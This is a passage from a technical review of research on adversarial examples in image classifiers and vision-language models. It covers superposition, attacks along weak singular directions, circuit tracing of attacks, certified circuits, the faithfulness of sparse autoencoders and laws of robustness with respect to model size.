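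Casper's answer is reasonable for a single layer, but it assumes that the layers of both networks hold the same amount of information. A deep network can spread a computation over more steps and may need to represent less at each one. The experiments also do not match his prediction closely:

- Huang and colleagues compared networks that use the same amount of computation per image, not the same number of parameters. Their rule for scaling depth and width gave about 2% higher robust accuracy than standard wide networks with roughly half the parameters.
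- They trained every network adversarially. The results show which shapes benefit most from adversarial training, and an ordinarily trained network of the same shape might behave differently.
- "Narrow" is relative. The standard wide networks in this comparison have hundreds of channels in their last stage for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so a moderately narrower one need not be a bottleneck for the classes.

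An earlier result comes closer to supporting the objection. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that reducing the width or depth of a network's later layers improves robustness, up to a limit. A network prepares to separate the classes in its later layers, so narrowing them should increase interference between classes, if it affects interference at all. However, a narrower layer can also stretch perturbations less, and *Robust Principles* (2023) attributes the improvement to this. This benefit could outweigh the harm from more interference. *Robust Principles* also found that robust ImageNet networks have a lower ratio of width to depth than ResNet-50, but Huang and colleagues say the earlier literature on depth and width has no clear consensus.

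The transformers with narrowed last layers come closer to a direct test because they were trained normally and differ only in the width of one layer. The attack succeeded almost equally often at every width, which supports neither Casper's worry nor the simple superposition prediction.

### Attacks along directions that a layer suppresses

An attack could work through interference, in which a false signal leaks into the network's reading of a class. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) propose that attacks instead make a network lose information. Their models take an image and a question as input and answer in text. A linear layer passes on almost nothing along its weakest directions, which are those with the smallest singular values. If an attack moves a representation towards these directions, the next layer receives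 less of the information the model needs to describe the image.

They tested Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet pictures, with ℓ∞ budgets between 0.002 and 0.005 (about 0.5/255 to 1.3/255). They first ran an existing attack that makes internal representations as different as possible from the clean ones and has no term for singular directions. The attack increased the share of the representation's squared length along the ten weakest singular directions in two kinds of linear layer, while the share along the ten strongest stayed the same or fell. They did not see this pattern in the attention layers.

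They then built an attack that explicitly pushes representations towards the weakest directions. It damaged the models' answers more than six other attacks did. Its advantage over the best of the six was large on Qwen2.5-VL but at most about 3% on Gemma 3. On Qwen2.5-VL, the best version used only the term that pushes representations towards the weakest directions. Pushing them towards the strongest directions caused much less damage. These experiments intervene on the proposed mechanism, which the superposition studies have not done in real networks. However, part of the attack's advantage may come from choosing the targeted layers by how well the attack performed on a validation set.

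The explanation for the differences between models is weaker. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues say that Qwen2.5-VL suffered most because it has the highest proportion of near-zero singular values. But by their own count, 27.7% of LLaVA-1.5's linear layers outside attention have a smallest singular value below 0.001, compared with 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.2% for Gemma 3. They also checked only whether each layer has at least one singular value that small, not how many it has.

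A larger share along the weak directions also does not prove that information was lost. For example, if a layer has singular values of 1 and 0.001 and an attack changes its input activation from (1, 0) to (1, 1), half of the activation's squared length now lies in the weak direction, but the layer's output changes by only 0.001. Information is lost only if the useful part shrinks. That would happen if the model rescaled the activation to length one before this layer, because the useful part would fall from 1 to 0.71. Transformers contain such rescaling steps, so this could happen, but the alignment measurements alone do not show that it does.

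Barsbey and colleagues study a layer's largest singular values, which show which perturbations it amplifies, while Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues study the smallest, which show which parts of a representation it discards. Neither group measures the overlap between features, and as the three-class example showed, layers with identical singular values can have different adversarial examples. If interference causes the errors, researchers should be able to predict which wrong classes gain, whereas lost information should mainly weaken the signal for the correct class. In one of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-VL's description of a coastal scene became meaningless, which looks like lost information, but in another, LLaVA-1.5 described an ambulance as a car crash, which could be either. In a classifier, researchers could separate the two by measuring how much of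 the change in the logits comes from a weaker signal for the correct class and how much from false signals for the others.

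## What route does an attack take through a large classifier, and can current methods trace it?

One of the most complete explanations of any part of a large image classifier is of the curve-detecting circuit that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network's weights. Each detector responds to curves at one orientation. Earlier detectors for similar orientations excite it, and those for the opposite orientation inhibit it. The researchers tested this account on photographs and artificial curves, then set the weights of a new circuit by hand so that it did the same job.

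To meet this standard, an explanation of an attack would have to identify the features that the perturbation changes at each layer and show from the weights how each change leads to the next. Someone could then use the explanation to build the perturbation, or to build a small circuit that fails in the same way. None of the studies that follow attacks through large classifiers meets this standard. They identify neurons and connections that behave differently under attack and, in one case, show that blocking certain connections largely restores the right answer.

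### Comparing neurons on clean and attacked images

In an early study, *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) made ten attacked versions of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Each version had to fool AlexNet, VGG-16 (another convolutional network) and ResNet-18 at once. The attacks targeted the ten classes that the networks considered least likely. They penalised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation but set no fixed limit on it.

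For each neuron, Dong and colleagues collected the 1% of real photographs and the 1% of attacked ones that activated it most. One VGG-16 neuron responded to birds' heads in real photographs. Among attacked images, it responded to many different objects, most of which the network now classified as birds, but not to attacked pictures of birds.

The same pattern appeared across the convolutional layers. Neurons that respond to many classes, such as detectors of colours and textures, still tended to respond to what an attacked image visibly shows, while neurons that respond to only a few related classes tended to respond as if it showed the attacker's target class. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, attacked images were 1.34 times as far from real images of their original class as those real images were from each other. Their distance to images of the target class was 0.76 times the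 usual distance between the two classes.

Dong and colleagues conclude that such neurons respond to small patterns that often occur with a class, rather than truly detecting objects. The evidence fits this, but it also fits a neuron that detects birds' heads and is slightly sensitive to something else, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's dense mixture. The evidence also reveals little about cause, because a neuron near the output that contributes to the answer "bird" will usually be active whenever the network gives that answer. Its high activation shows that the attack has taken effect by that layer, but does not show how the effect reached it.

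In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that some perturbations weaken the signal for the correct class, some strengthen the signal for a wrong one, and others do both. They also linked the sensitivity of hidden neurons to the visual concepts those neurons respond to. Their analysis of these neurons compares activations, so it does not establish which changes caused the error.

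*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) comes closer to tracing a route. It defines a datapath as a group of critical neurons and the connections between them. The method looks for a set of neurons that keeps the network's prediction nearly the same when the others are removed, penalizing larger sets. Checking every set would take too long, so the method approximates the answer with backpropagation, which also provides gradients. In one example, an attack made the network classify a panda as a monkey, and the researchers compared the attacked picture's datapath with those of normal pictures.

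A datapath is defined by what the network would predict without the other neurons, so the definition involves an intervention. But comparing the datapaths of a clean image and an attacked one is not an intervention, so a neuron found only in the attacked image's path may have caused the error or merely responded to it. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), an interactive tool that displays the pathways clean and attacked images activate, has the same limitation, though it can suggest where to look.

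A direct test, called activation patching, would run the network on the attacked image but give the suspected neurons their activations from the clean image. If this restores the correct answer, the attack depends on something those neurons carry; otherwise, it has another route. Newer methods patch connections instead of neurons.

### Finding connections in a vision transformer

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Vi-CD, a method for finding circuits in vision transformers. In these models, attention heads move information between image patches, and MLP blocks, which are small networks, process each patch separately. Each head and block reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it, so any component can influence any later one. Vi-CD treats each of these links between components as an edge and looks for the few edges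 that matter for a task.

It uses pairs of images. One contains the object to recognise, and in the other an image-editing program has cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. Let $r_u(x)$ be the output of component $u$ on the original image $x$, and $r_u(\tilde x)$ its output on the edited one. The input to a later component $v$ is then

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big],$$

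where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Edges in the circuit carry information from the original image, and all the others carry what the network would compute if the object were missing. Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the logit of the correct class by less than a set threshold.

A transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads would have far too many edges to test in this way if each head received its inputs separately. Vi-CD lets all the heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges, which leaves about 2,000. Żukowska and colleagues found circuits for ImageNet classes using 128 correctly classified photographs per class. On a standard vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified images of their class almost perfectly. The best competing method, which estimates the importance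 of edges from gradients, produced circuits of similar accuracy with about ten times as many edges.

Two circuits for the same class, found from different samples of photographs, overlapped only partly. Their Jaccard similarity (the number of edges they share divided by the number in at least one of them) was 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues think the network has several overlapping ways of recognising the same class. If so, an attack may be able to use another route when one is blocked.

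### Text that misleads CLIP

Żukowska and colleagues then used Vi-CD on typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. CLIP can classify images by matching them with class names, and the word "orange" on a photograph of something else can make CLIP label it "orange". The picture with text serves as the original image and the same picture without text as the version with the information removed, so the edges Vi-CD keeps are those that carry the text's influence.

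To block that influence, they first averaged the difference between each component's activations with and without text, after scaling the activations to the same length. This gives a direction $v$ for each component and image patch. When the model sees a new image with activation $h$, they change the activation to

$$h' = h - \alpha \,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{h^\top v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\right) v .$$

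If $\alpha$ is 1, this removes the part of $h$ that points along $v$. If $h$ points the other way, the ReLU leaves it unchanged. They make this change only in the components that send information along the circuit's edges.

The table shows average results on ImageNet pictures. Attack success is the share of pictures that the model assigns to the class named by the text.

| Layout of the text | Attack success, before and after | Accuracy without text, before and after | Accuracy with text, before and after |
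|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to reduce attack success by 90%, so the effect on accuracy is more informative than that reduction. When the picture contained one large word, the intervention recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the text. It lowered accuracy on pictures without text by only about one percentage point. Making the same change to an equal number of edges outside the circuit did not have this effect. Unlike the comparisons of neurons, this is causal evidence that the chosen edges carry the influence of the text. Interventions limited to early layers also worked, so part of the route lies in those layers.

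However, the three rows may not be separate tests. Żukowska and colleagues also measured how well each word misleads the model without any intervention. For the twelve words with individual results in both sets of measurements, attack success averages about 39% for one large word, 60% for many small words and 67% for words along the border. In the intervention experiment, success before the intervention is about 39% for all three layouts. Either that experiment used pictures with one large word throughout, or one set of figures contains an error. If it used only pictures with one large word, it does not show how well the method protects against the other two layouts.

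Typographic attacks are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, although they do leave the true class unchanged. Anyone can see the added text, and it can change a pixel from black to white, far beyond the usual ImageNet perturbation budget. The cause of the error is also much easier to understand. CLIP learned from pictures and captions, and words in a picture often match its caption, so responding to them was useful in training.

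In their other attack experiment, Żukowska and colleagues also used words, adding danger-related ones to captions. Using circuits for three weapon classes, they reduced the attack's success rate from 11.7% to about 5%. Neither experiment shows whether Vi-CD can trace a PGD perturbation. In principle it could, with the attacked and clean images replacing the pictures with and without text. Averaging would be harder, because PGD makes a different perturbation for each image and the internal changes could cancel out. Attacks that all aim at the same class would be a sensible place to start.

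Even a successful trace of this kind would be less detailed than the account of the curve circuit. An edge between an attention head and an MLP block carries hundreds of numbers for each image patch. Vi-CD shows that the edge matters, but not which features those numbers represent or how the head computed them.

### Predicting a new mistake

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) tested explanations by using them to predict new errors. They made adversarial images by changing an image generator's internal representation instead of individual pixels. People can see the resulting patterns and often recognise something in them.

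From these patterns, the researchers inferred which objects the classifier wrongly associated with a class. To test an inference, they pasted one ordinary photograph into another and checked whether the classifier made the predicted mistake. Making these images requires no gradient or further search, so if the classifier does make the mistake, the association also holds for natural images and is not just a product of the optimiser.

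This meets part of the standard set by the curve circuit, since a person can construct a new attack from the explanation alone, but it does not show which layers or connections produce the association. A pasted object, like text, is a large, visible change, and the method depends on a person recognising the pattern. An ordinary PGD perturbation has no pattern that a person can recognise, so its explanation would have to provide the new prediction in another form, such as a pattern calculated from the weights.

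### Are circuits faithful on attacked images?

Researchers usually find a circuit from clean images and check it on similar ones. To explain an attack, the circuit also has to reproduce the network's mistakes. Żukowska and colleagues measure how accurately a circuit classifies pictures of its own class, which does not test whether it reproduces those mistakes.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a related weakness, that a circuit can change when researchers choose slightly different example images. Their method takes the examples of a class and makes 1,000 random subsets, leaving out each image with probability 0.6. It runs an existing circuit-finding method on every subset and keeps only the components that are statistically certain to appear in more than 95% of the results. The guarantee covers up to

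$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the set of examples, where $\tau$ is the required share and $p_{\text{del}}$ the probability of leaving out an image. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the fraction is 1.17, so $r = 1$. Someone may add, remove or replace one image. Larger sets of examples allow larger values of $r$.

The formula holds because a random subset contains none of the $r$ changed images with probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, and in that case the result cannot change. The share of results that include a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. For one changed image, the limit is 0.4, so a component that appears in more than 95% of the results before the change still appears in more than 55% afterwards.

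The theorem in *Certified Circuits* states that the method's decision about a component stays the same, but the argument shows only that most subsets won't reject the component. To be included, a component must appear in 95% of the results. Suppose a circuit-finding method includes a neuron whenever the subset contains at least one of six particular photographs. The neuron appears in $1 - 0.6^6 = 95.3\%$ of the results, which is enough to enter the certified circuit. After someone deletes one of the six photographs, it appears in only $1 - 0.6^5 = 92.2\%$ and drops out.

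In either form, the guarantee concerns which images researchers use to find the circuit, but not changes to the pixels of an image that the circuit then processes. The experiments also show why high accuracy can be the wrong goal for explaining errors. Anani and colleagues tested circuits for 100 classes in ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and measured how often each circuit recognised images of its own class. ImageNet-C contains corrupted photographs, OOD-CV contains objects in unusual conditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to misclassify.

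| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet-A, the full network is almost always wrong and the certified circuits are almost always right, so they disagree on most images. The circuits may be more accurate partly because each one keeps the channels that respond to its own class and loses many that support other classes. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a bias towards that class raises its score. Anani and colleagues take the high accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues. That may be true, but if those cues are what make the full network fail, a circuit without them cannot explain the failure.

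The guarantee in Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, is closer to what a study of attacks needs. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays close to that of the full network for every image within a budget:

$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert_p \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon .$$

Each of the circuit's logits, computed with the remaining activations fixed, must be within $\delta$ of the full network's. If an attack gives a wrong class the highest logit in the full network by more than $2\delta$, that class also has the highest logit in the circuit, so the circuit reproduces the mistake.

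To prove the property, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed limits on a network's outputs, then checks how far apart the two sets of logits can be. Hadad and colleagues report that very small perturbations can make a network disagree with a circuit that was found by testing sample images. Anani and colleagues point out that the verifiers restrict this approach to small models and datasets, such as MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of traffic signs. The approach can't yet certify a circuit in a classifier as large as CLIP.

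Hadad and colleagues also show that a faithful circuit may contain parts that only cancel each other. In one of their examples, a small network combines its inputs with XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One circuit in it computes

$$x_2 \oplus x_1 \oplus x_1 = x_2 .$$

Removing either copy of $x_1$ alone changes the output, so both seem necessary, but removing both changes nothing. A method that tests one edge at a time, as Vi-CD does, can keep such a pair, which would then look like part of the route in a trace of an attack.

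### Are sparse features faithful on attacked images?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could label the features that a list of edges leaves unnamed, but only if they still describe the activations accurately on attacked images. Researchers train SAEs on ordinary images, and earlier studies that counted active features in attacked ResNets did not check whether the reconstructions preserved the attack's effect.

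Stevinson and colleagues made this check on a version of CLIP with a 12-layer vision transformer, the same model that Żukowska and colleagues used for typographic attacks. They inserted existing SAEs into the running model one at a time, so that the next layer received the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations. Each SAE describes 768 activations with a dictionary of 49,152 directions. They used 10,000 pairs of clean and successfully attacked ImageNet pictures, and the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, about 5/255. Accuracy without an SAE is therefore 100% on the clean pictures and 0% on the attacked ones.

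| Layer with the SAE | Clean | Random noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 85% | 11% |

Up to layer 8, replacing the activation with the SAE's reconstruction hardly affects the result on any kind of picture. The attack still works without whatever the SAE's features cannot describe, so those features seem to capture the part of the activation that fools the model. This is encouraging for tracing attacks with SAEs. At layer 11, the reconstruction restores the right answer for 11% of attacked pictures but loses it for 14% of clean ones, so it describes both kinds poorly at that layer.

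However, accuracy counts every wrong answer the same, so it does not measure whether the model makes the same mistake with the SAE as without it. If an attack made the model classify a dog as a toaster and the SAE's reconstruction changed the prediction to a bucket, accuracy would stay at zero even though the reconstruction had not preserved the attack's effect. The results with noise make this less likely, since they show that the SAEs can handle some unusual inputs. A stricter test would compare the predicted classes and the changes in the logits with and without the SAE.

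Stevinson and colleagues also compare which SAE features clean, noisy and attacked images activate at each layer, but they describe this work as preliminary. The comparison does not identify which features cause an error. The next step would be to set individual features in an attacked image back to their clean values and see which ones restore the correct answer.

### Proving how far a replacement can be wrong

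Testing some attacked inputs cannot rule out worse ones, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate an upper limit on the error over a whole region of activations. They study two kinds of interpretable replacement network, SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse features to imitate the output of an MLP block. All their experiments are on language models, so the results apply to image classifiers only by analogy.

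They first rephrased sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after. When they replaced a single word with a synonym, the Jaccard similarity in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 (about 8 shared features) for GPT-2's SAEs to 0.70 (about 16) for its transcoders. When another language model rewrote the whole sentence, the lowest similarity fell to 0.05 (about 2).

The model itself may process the new sentence differently, so such changes do not prove that the replacement is wrong. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the single-word swaps. This is even clearer for adversarial images, because an attack changes the network's answer, and a faithful description of its activations should therefore change too. If the replacement's features stayed the same, it might be missing the attack.

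What matters is whether the replacement still matches the part of the model it stands for. Ladner and Althoff call a transcoder δ-equivalent on a set of activations $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(h) - \mathrm{TC}(h) \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H},$$

where $\mathrm{TC}$ is the transcoder. For an SAE, the condition compares the reconstruction with $h$ itself. Their main theoretical result, a soundness proposition, covers sets in which each activation can vary independently between a lower and an upper limit. It states that if their algorithm accepts a value of δ, no point in the set has a larger error. The algorithm may reject a value that is in fact correct, because it works with approximate limits, but it never accepts one that is too small.

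The algorithm calculates the range of each feature's input and encloses the nonlinear activation function between straight lines. It then subtracts one network from the other before calculating the limits on their difference, which gives tighter limits because the two networks largely agree. Suppose one computes $h$, the other computes $0.9h$, and $h$ lies between −1 and 1. The difference is $0.1h$, whose magnitude is at most 0.1. Calculating the two ranges separately would only show that the magnitude is at most 1.9.

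Ladner and Althoff proved that the error of GPT-2's SAE at layer 1 is typically below 1 in every activation. An error of that size matters, because rephrasing the sentence changes the model's own activations by similar amounts. The errors were larger in later layers, and not only because the algorithm's bounds are loose, since attacks also found large errors there. Errors were also generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input.

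They then trained GPT-2's layer 6 SAE further, with a penalty on the largest possible error within each set. The proven limit on that error fell by about 90%, and the SAE used fewer features, 13.9 on average. But only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to remain among the strongest throughout the set. Better faithfulness did not make the features stable, probably in part because GPT-2 is itself sensitive to these changes.

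The guarantee depends on the set of activations, which Ladner and Althoff build from activations recorded for the rephrased sentences. The set may also include combinations that no sentence produces. In one example, a request about how to "culture a sample" activates features for biology, and an attack removes all of them. They found that attack by searching within the set, so they did not show that any actual sentence has this effect.

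For images, the perturbation budget gives a natural starting set, since an ℓ∞ limit lets each pixel value vary independently. It is hard to calculate where the earlier layers can move that set, because the calculated limits widen from layer to layer until they are too loose to be useful. Ladner and Althoff propose checking one block at a time and proving that everything a block can produce lies within the set already checked for the next block. So far this fails even for GPT-2, where the set for the SAE at layer 6 is about five times too small.

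## How do model size and dataset simplicity change the problem?

Researchers who want a classifier they can verify or reverse-engineer usually shrink the network or simplify the images, and often do both. A "small" network may have few parameters (the weights and biases learned in training), few layers, or narrow layers. "Simple" data may have few pixels, few classes, or classes that are far apart. These properties differ in how they affect robustness and how easy the network is to understand, so a finding about small models on simple data is hard to interpret unless researchers have varied each property separately.

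The usual datasets differ in several ways at once. The ImageNet row below assumes the common image size of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Dataset | Values per image | Training images | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 length if every value changes by the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 60,000 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.031 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | about 1.3 million | 0.016 | 6.1 |

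An attacker can change each value in an ImageNet image only about a twentieth as much as a value in an MNIST image, but the ImageNet image has 192 times as many values. If a linear classifier used weights of the same size on both datasets, the attack would move its score about ten times as far on ImageNet.

The number of pixel values overstates how freely images vary, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites estimates that MNIST digits vary in slightly more than 10 effective dimensions and ImageNet photographs in about 40. The two datasets therefore differ much less in effective dimension than in pixel count.

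The distance between classes limits the largest perturbation, ε, that a classifier can withstand. If two images of different classes differ by no more than 2ε in every pixel, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can get both right. At ε = 0.5 on MNIST, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The usual ε of 0.3 prevents this because black and white pixels differ by 1, which is more than 2ε = 0.6.

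Fashion-MNIST allows a cleaner comparison than the datasets in the table. It has the same image size and number of classes as MNIST but is harder to classify, so a difference in results between the two must come from the content of the images.

### Larger networks and adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a hidden layer of 64 neurons, for about 13,000 parameters. They repeatedly doubled the number of filters and hidden neurons, which roughly quadrupled the parameters each time. They trained each size of network on clean images, FGSM images or PGD images, with ε = 0.3 for both attacks.

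Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but with PGD training they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack, and attacks made on other networks fooled them less often. Even when trained only on clean images, larger networks resisted FGSM somewhat better, mostly when the perturbations were small.

Bubeck and Sellke read approximate numbers off the published curve. Robust accuracy jumps from about 10%, which is chance, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reaches about 95% at 3 million. A network of that size scored 89.3% under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran, so the curve probably reflects a weaker attack.

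Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure of small networks to the shape of the decision boundary. A boundary that does not cross the box of perturbed images around each example has to bend more than one that only separates the examples, and a small network cannot represent the more curved boundary.

This explanation is incomplete for MNIST, where thresholding the pixels removes most of the perturbation. Thresholding needs two ReLUs, and even the smallest network has two filters in its first layer. Neither ReLU's output decreases as a pixel gets brighter, so the pooling step, which keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, would not interfere with the thresholding. The remaining layers would then receive a nearly clean digit at half the resolution, which should be enough to do far better than chance. If so, the network collapses to a single answer at least partly because training fails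 to find a robust solution that the network could represent.

### A lower limit on the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke prove a general result about size. They measure robustness with the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, the greatest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. A function with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change its answer abruptly. For $n$ training images with $d$ values each and a model with $p$ parameters, they show that, ignoring constants and logarithms,

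$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the amount of random noise in the labels, and $\eta$ is how far the model's average squared error on the training images falls below $\sigma^2$. A model can get below that level only by partly memorising the noise.

The argument is short in the simplest case, where the labels are random and equal to +1 or −1:

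1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. In high dimensions, such a function has nearly the same output on almost all inputs. The chance that it fits all $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
2. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms.
3. The chance that any of them fits the labels is therefore at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

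Solving for $L$ gives $L \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$. A model with one parameter per training image can fit MNIST-sized data, but its Lipschitz constant must be about √784 = 28 times that of a smooth model. A smooth fit needs about $nd$ = 47 million parameters. This bound is nearly tight, because a sum of $n$ smooth bumps, one centred on each training image, fits the labels with $n(d+1)$ parameters.

The proof requires three conditions:

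- The data must satisfy isoperimetry, the property used in step 1. High-dimensional Gaussian distributions and points spread evenly over a sphere have it. The data may also be a mixture of such distributions, provided there are few compared with $n$.
- A small change in the parameters must change the function only slightly, and the parameters may not be astronomically large.
- The labels must contain noise. Without it, a small and smooth model might fit the data perfectly.

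The theorem covers deep networks, with a weaker limit of $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$ for $D$ layers. This is weak evidence for making networks deeper rather than wider, because the dependence on depth nearly disappears if the layers together stretch their inputs only moderately. Training a small network to copy a large one does not avoid the limit.

Later work relaxes Bubeck and Sellke's conditions. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses networks whose weights have no size limit, a case they left open. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) includes models with several outputs, such as classifiers. The amount of data matters as well as the number of parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) describes an earlier result that, for Gaussian classes, learning to withstand ℓ∞ attacks can take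 about √$d$ times as many examples as learning to classify clean inputs.

### Does the limit explain real networks?

Bubeck and Sellke compare their limit with the MNIST curve, but call the comparison highly speculative. They replace the 784 pixels with an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks in the experiment became robust at 200,000 to 3 million. The ranges overlap, but this depends heavily on the choice of effective dimension. The comparison also treats the error of a couple of per cent in good MNIST models as if it were label noise, and applies an ℓ2 result to ℓ∞ attacks.

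Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet simply because networks are too small. Their prediction depends on two high numbers. They count 14 million training images, but classifiers for the usual 1,000 classes train on about 1.3 million. They also assume an effective dimension of a few thousand, although one of the estimates they cite is about 40. With 1.3 million images and 40 dimensions, the minimum would be 52 million parameters, which existing networks exceed. They have a reason to prefer a dimension above 40, since data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, but nobody has measured how much higher it should be.

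The limit is also only a minimum. Networks below it are too small to fit noisy training data smoothly, but a larger network may still not be robust or accurate on new images. The sum of bumps, for example, fits its training images smoothly but may have learned nothing about other images.

### How far does scaling go on CIFAR-10?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what additional size and data achieve in practice. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million CIFAR-10-like pictures from image generators. All were WideResNets, residual networks with extra channels. They then fitted the formula

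$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E ,$$

where $L$ is a loss that combines clean and attacked images, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Lower-quality generated pictures raise $B$ and $E$.

When the training images are good, extra computation is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. It reached 70.69% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.59% with a network of 79 million parameters and the same amount of computation. Their largest training run reached 73.71%, a record at the time, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

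The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Matching estimated human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks actually trained, so the plateau's level is much less certain than the slow rate of improvement.

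They also checked whether the remaining errors were really errors. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those, the image clearly showed another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. So about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set violates the assumption behind RobustBench that attacks at this budget leave the true class unchanged. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

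People would average 90.46% on the whole attacked test set, assuming they correctly classify every image that the network did. This is close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement may be a coincidence. People scored about 64% on the difficult images under attack and about 25 points higher on the clean versions. They therefore misclassified about 11% of these images even before the attack, which accounts for roughly 3 of the 9.5 points of human error. Which images are invalid also depends on the network under attack, because attacks on robust networks tend to change the visible object more. Attacks on a better network would produce different images, and the human score might change.

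CIFAR-10 is thus an awkward middle case. Its images are so small that a permitted perturbation can make a picture of one animal look like another. This complicates any mechanistic account of a robust network's mistakes, since some of them are fully explained by what the picture now shows.

### Counting the features that a network uses

Size may also determine what adversarial training does inside a network. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition, as Gorton and Lewis observed. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues test this prediction on networks of different sizes and tasks of different difficulty. They needed a measure of superposition that doesn't require knowing a network's true features.

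They train an SAE on a layer and add up how strongly each SAE feature $i$ activates over many images. Dividing by the total for all features gives its share $p_i$. The number of effective features is then

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i ,$$

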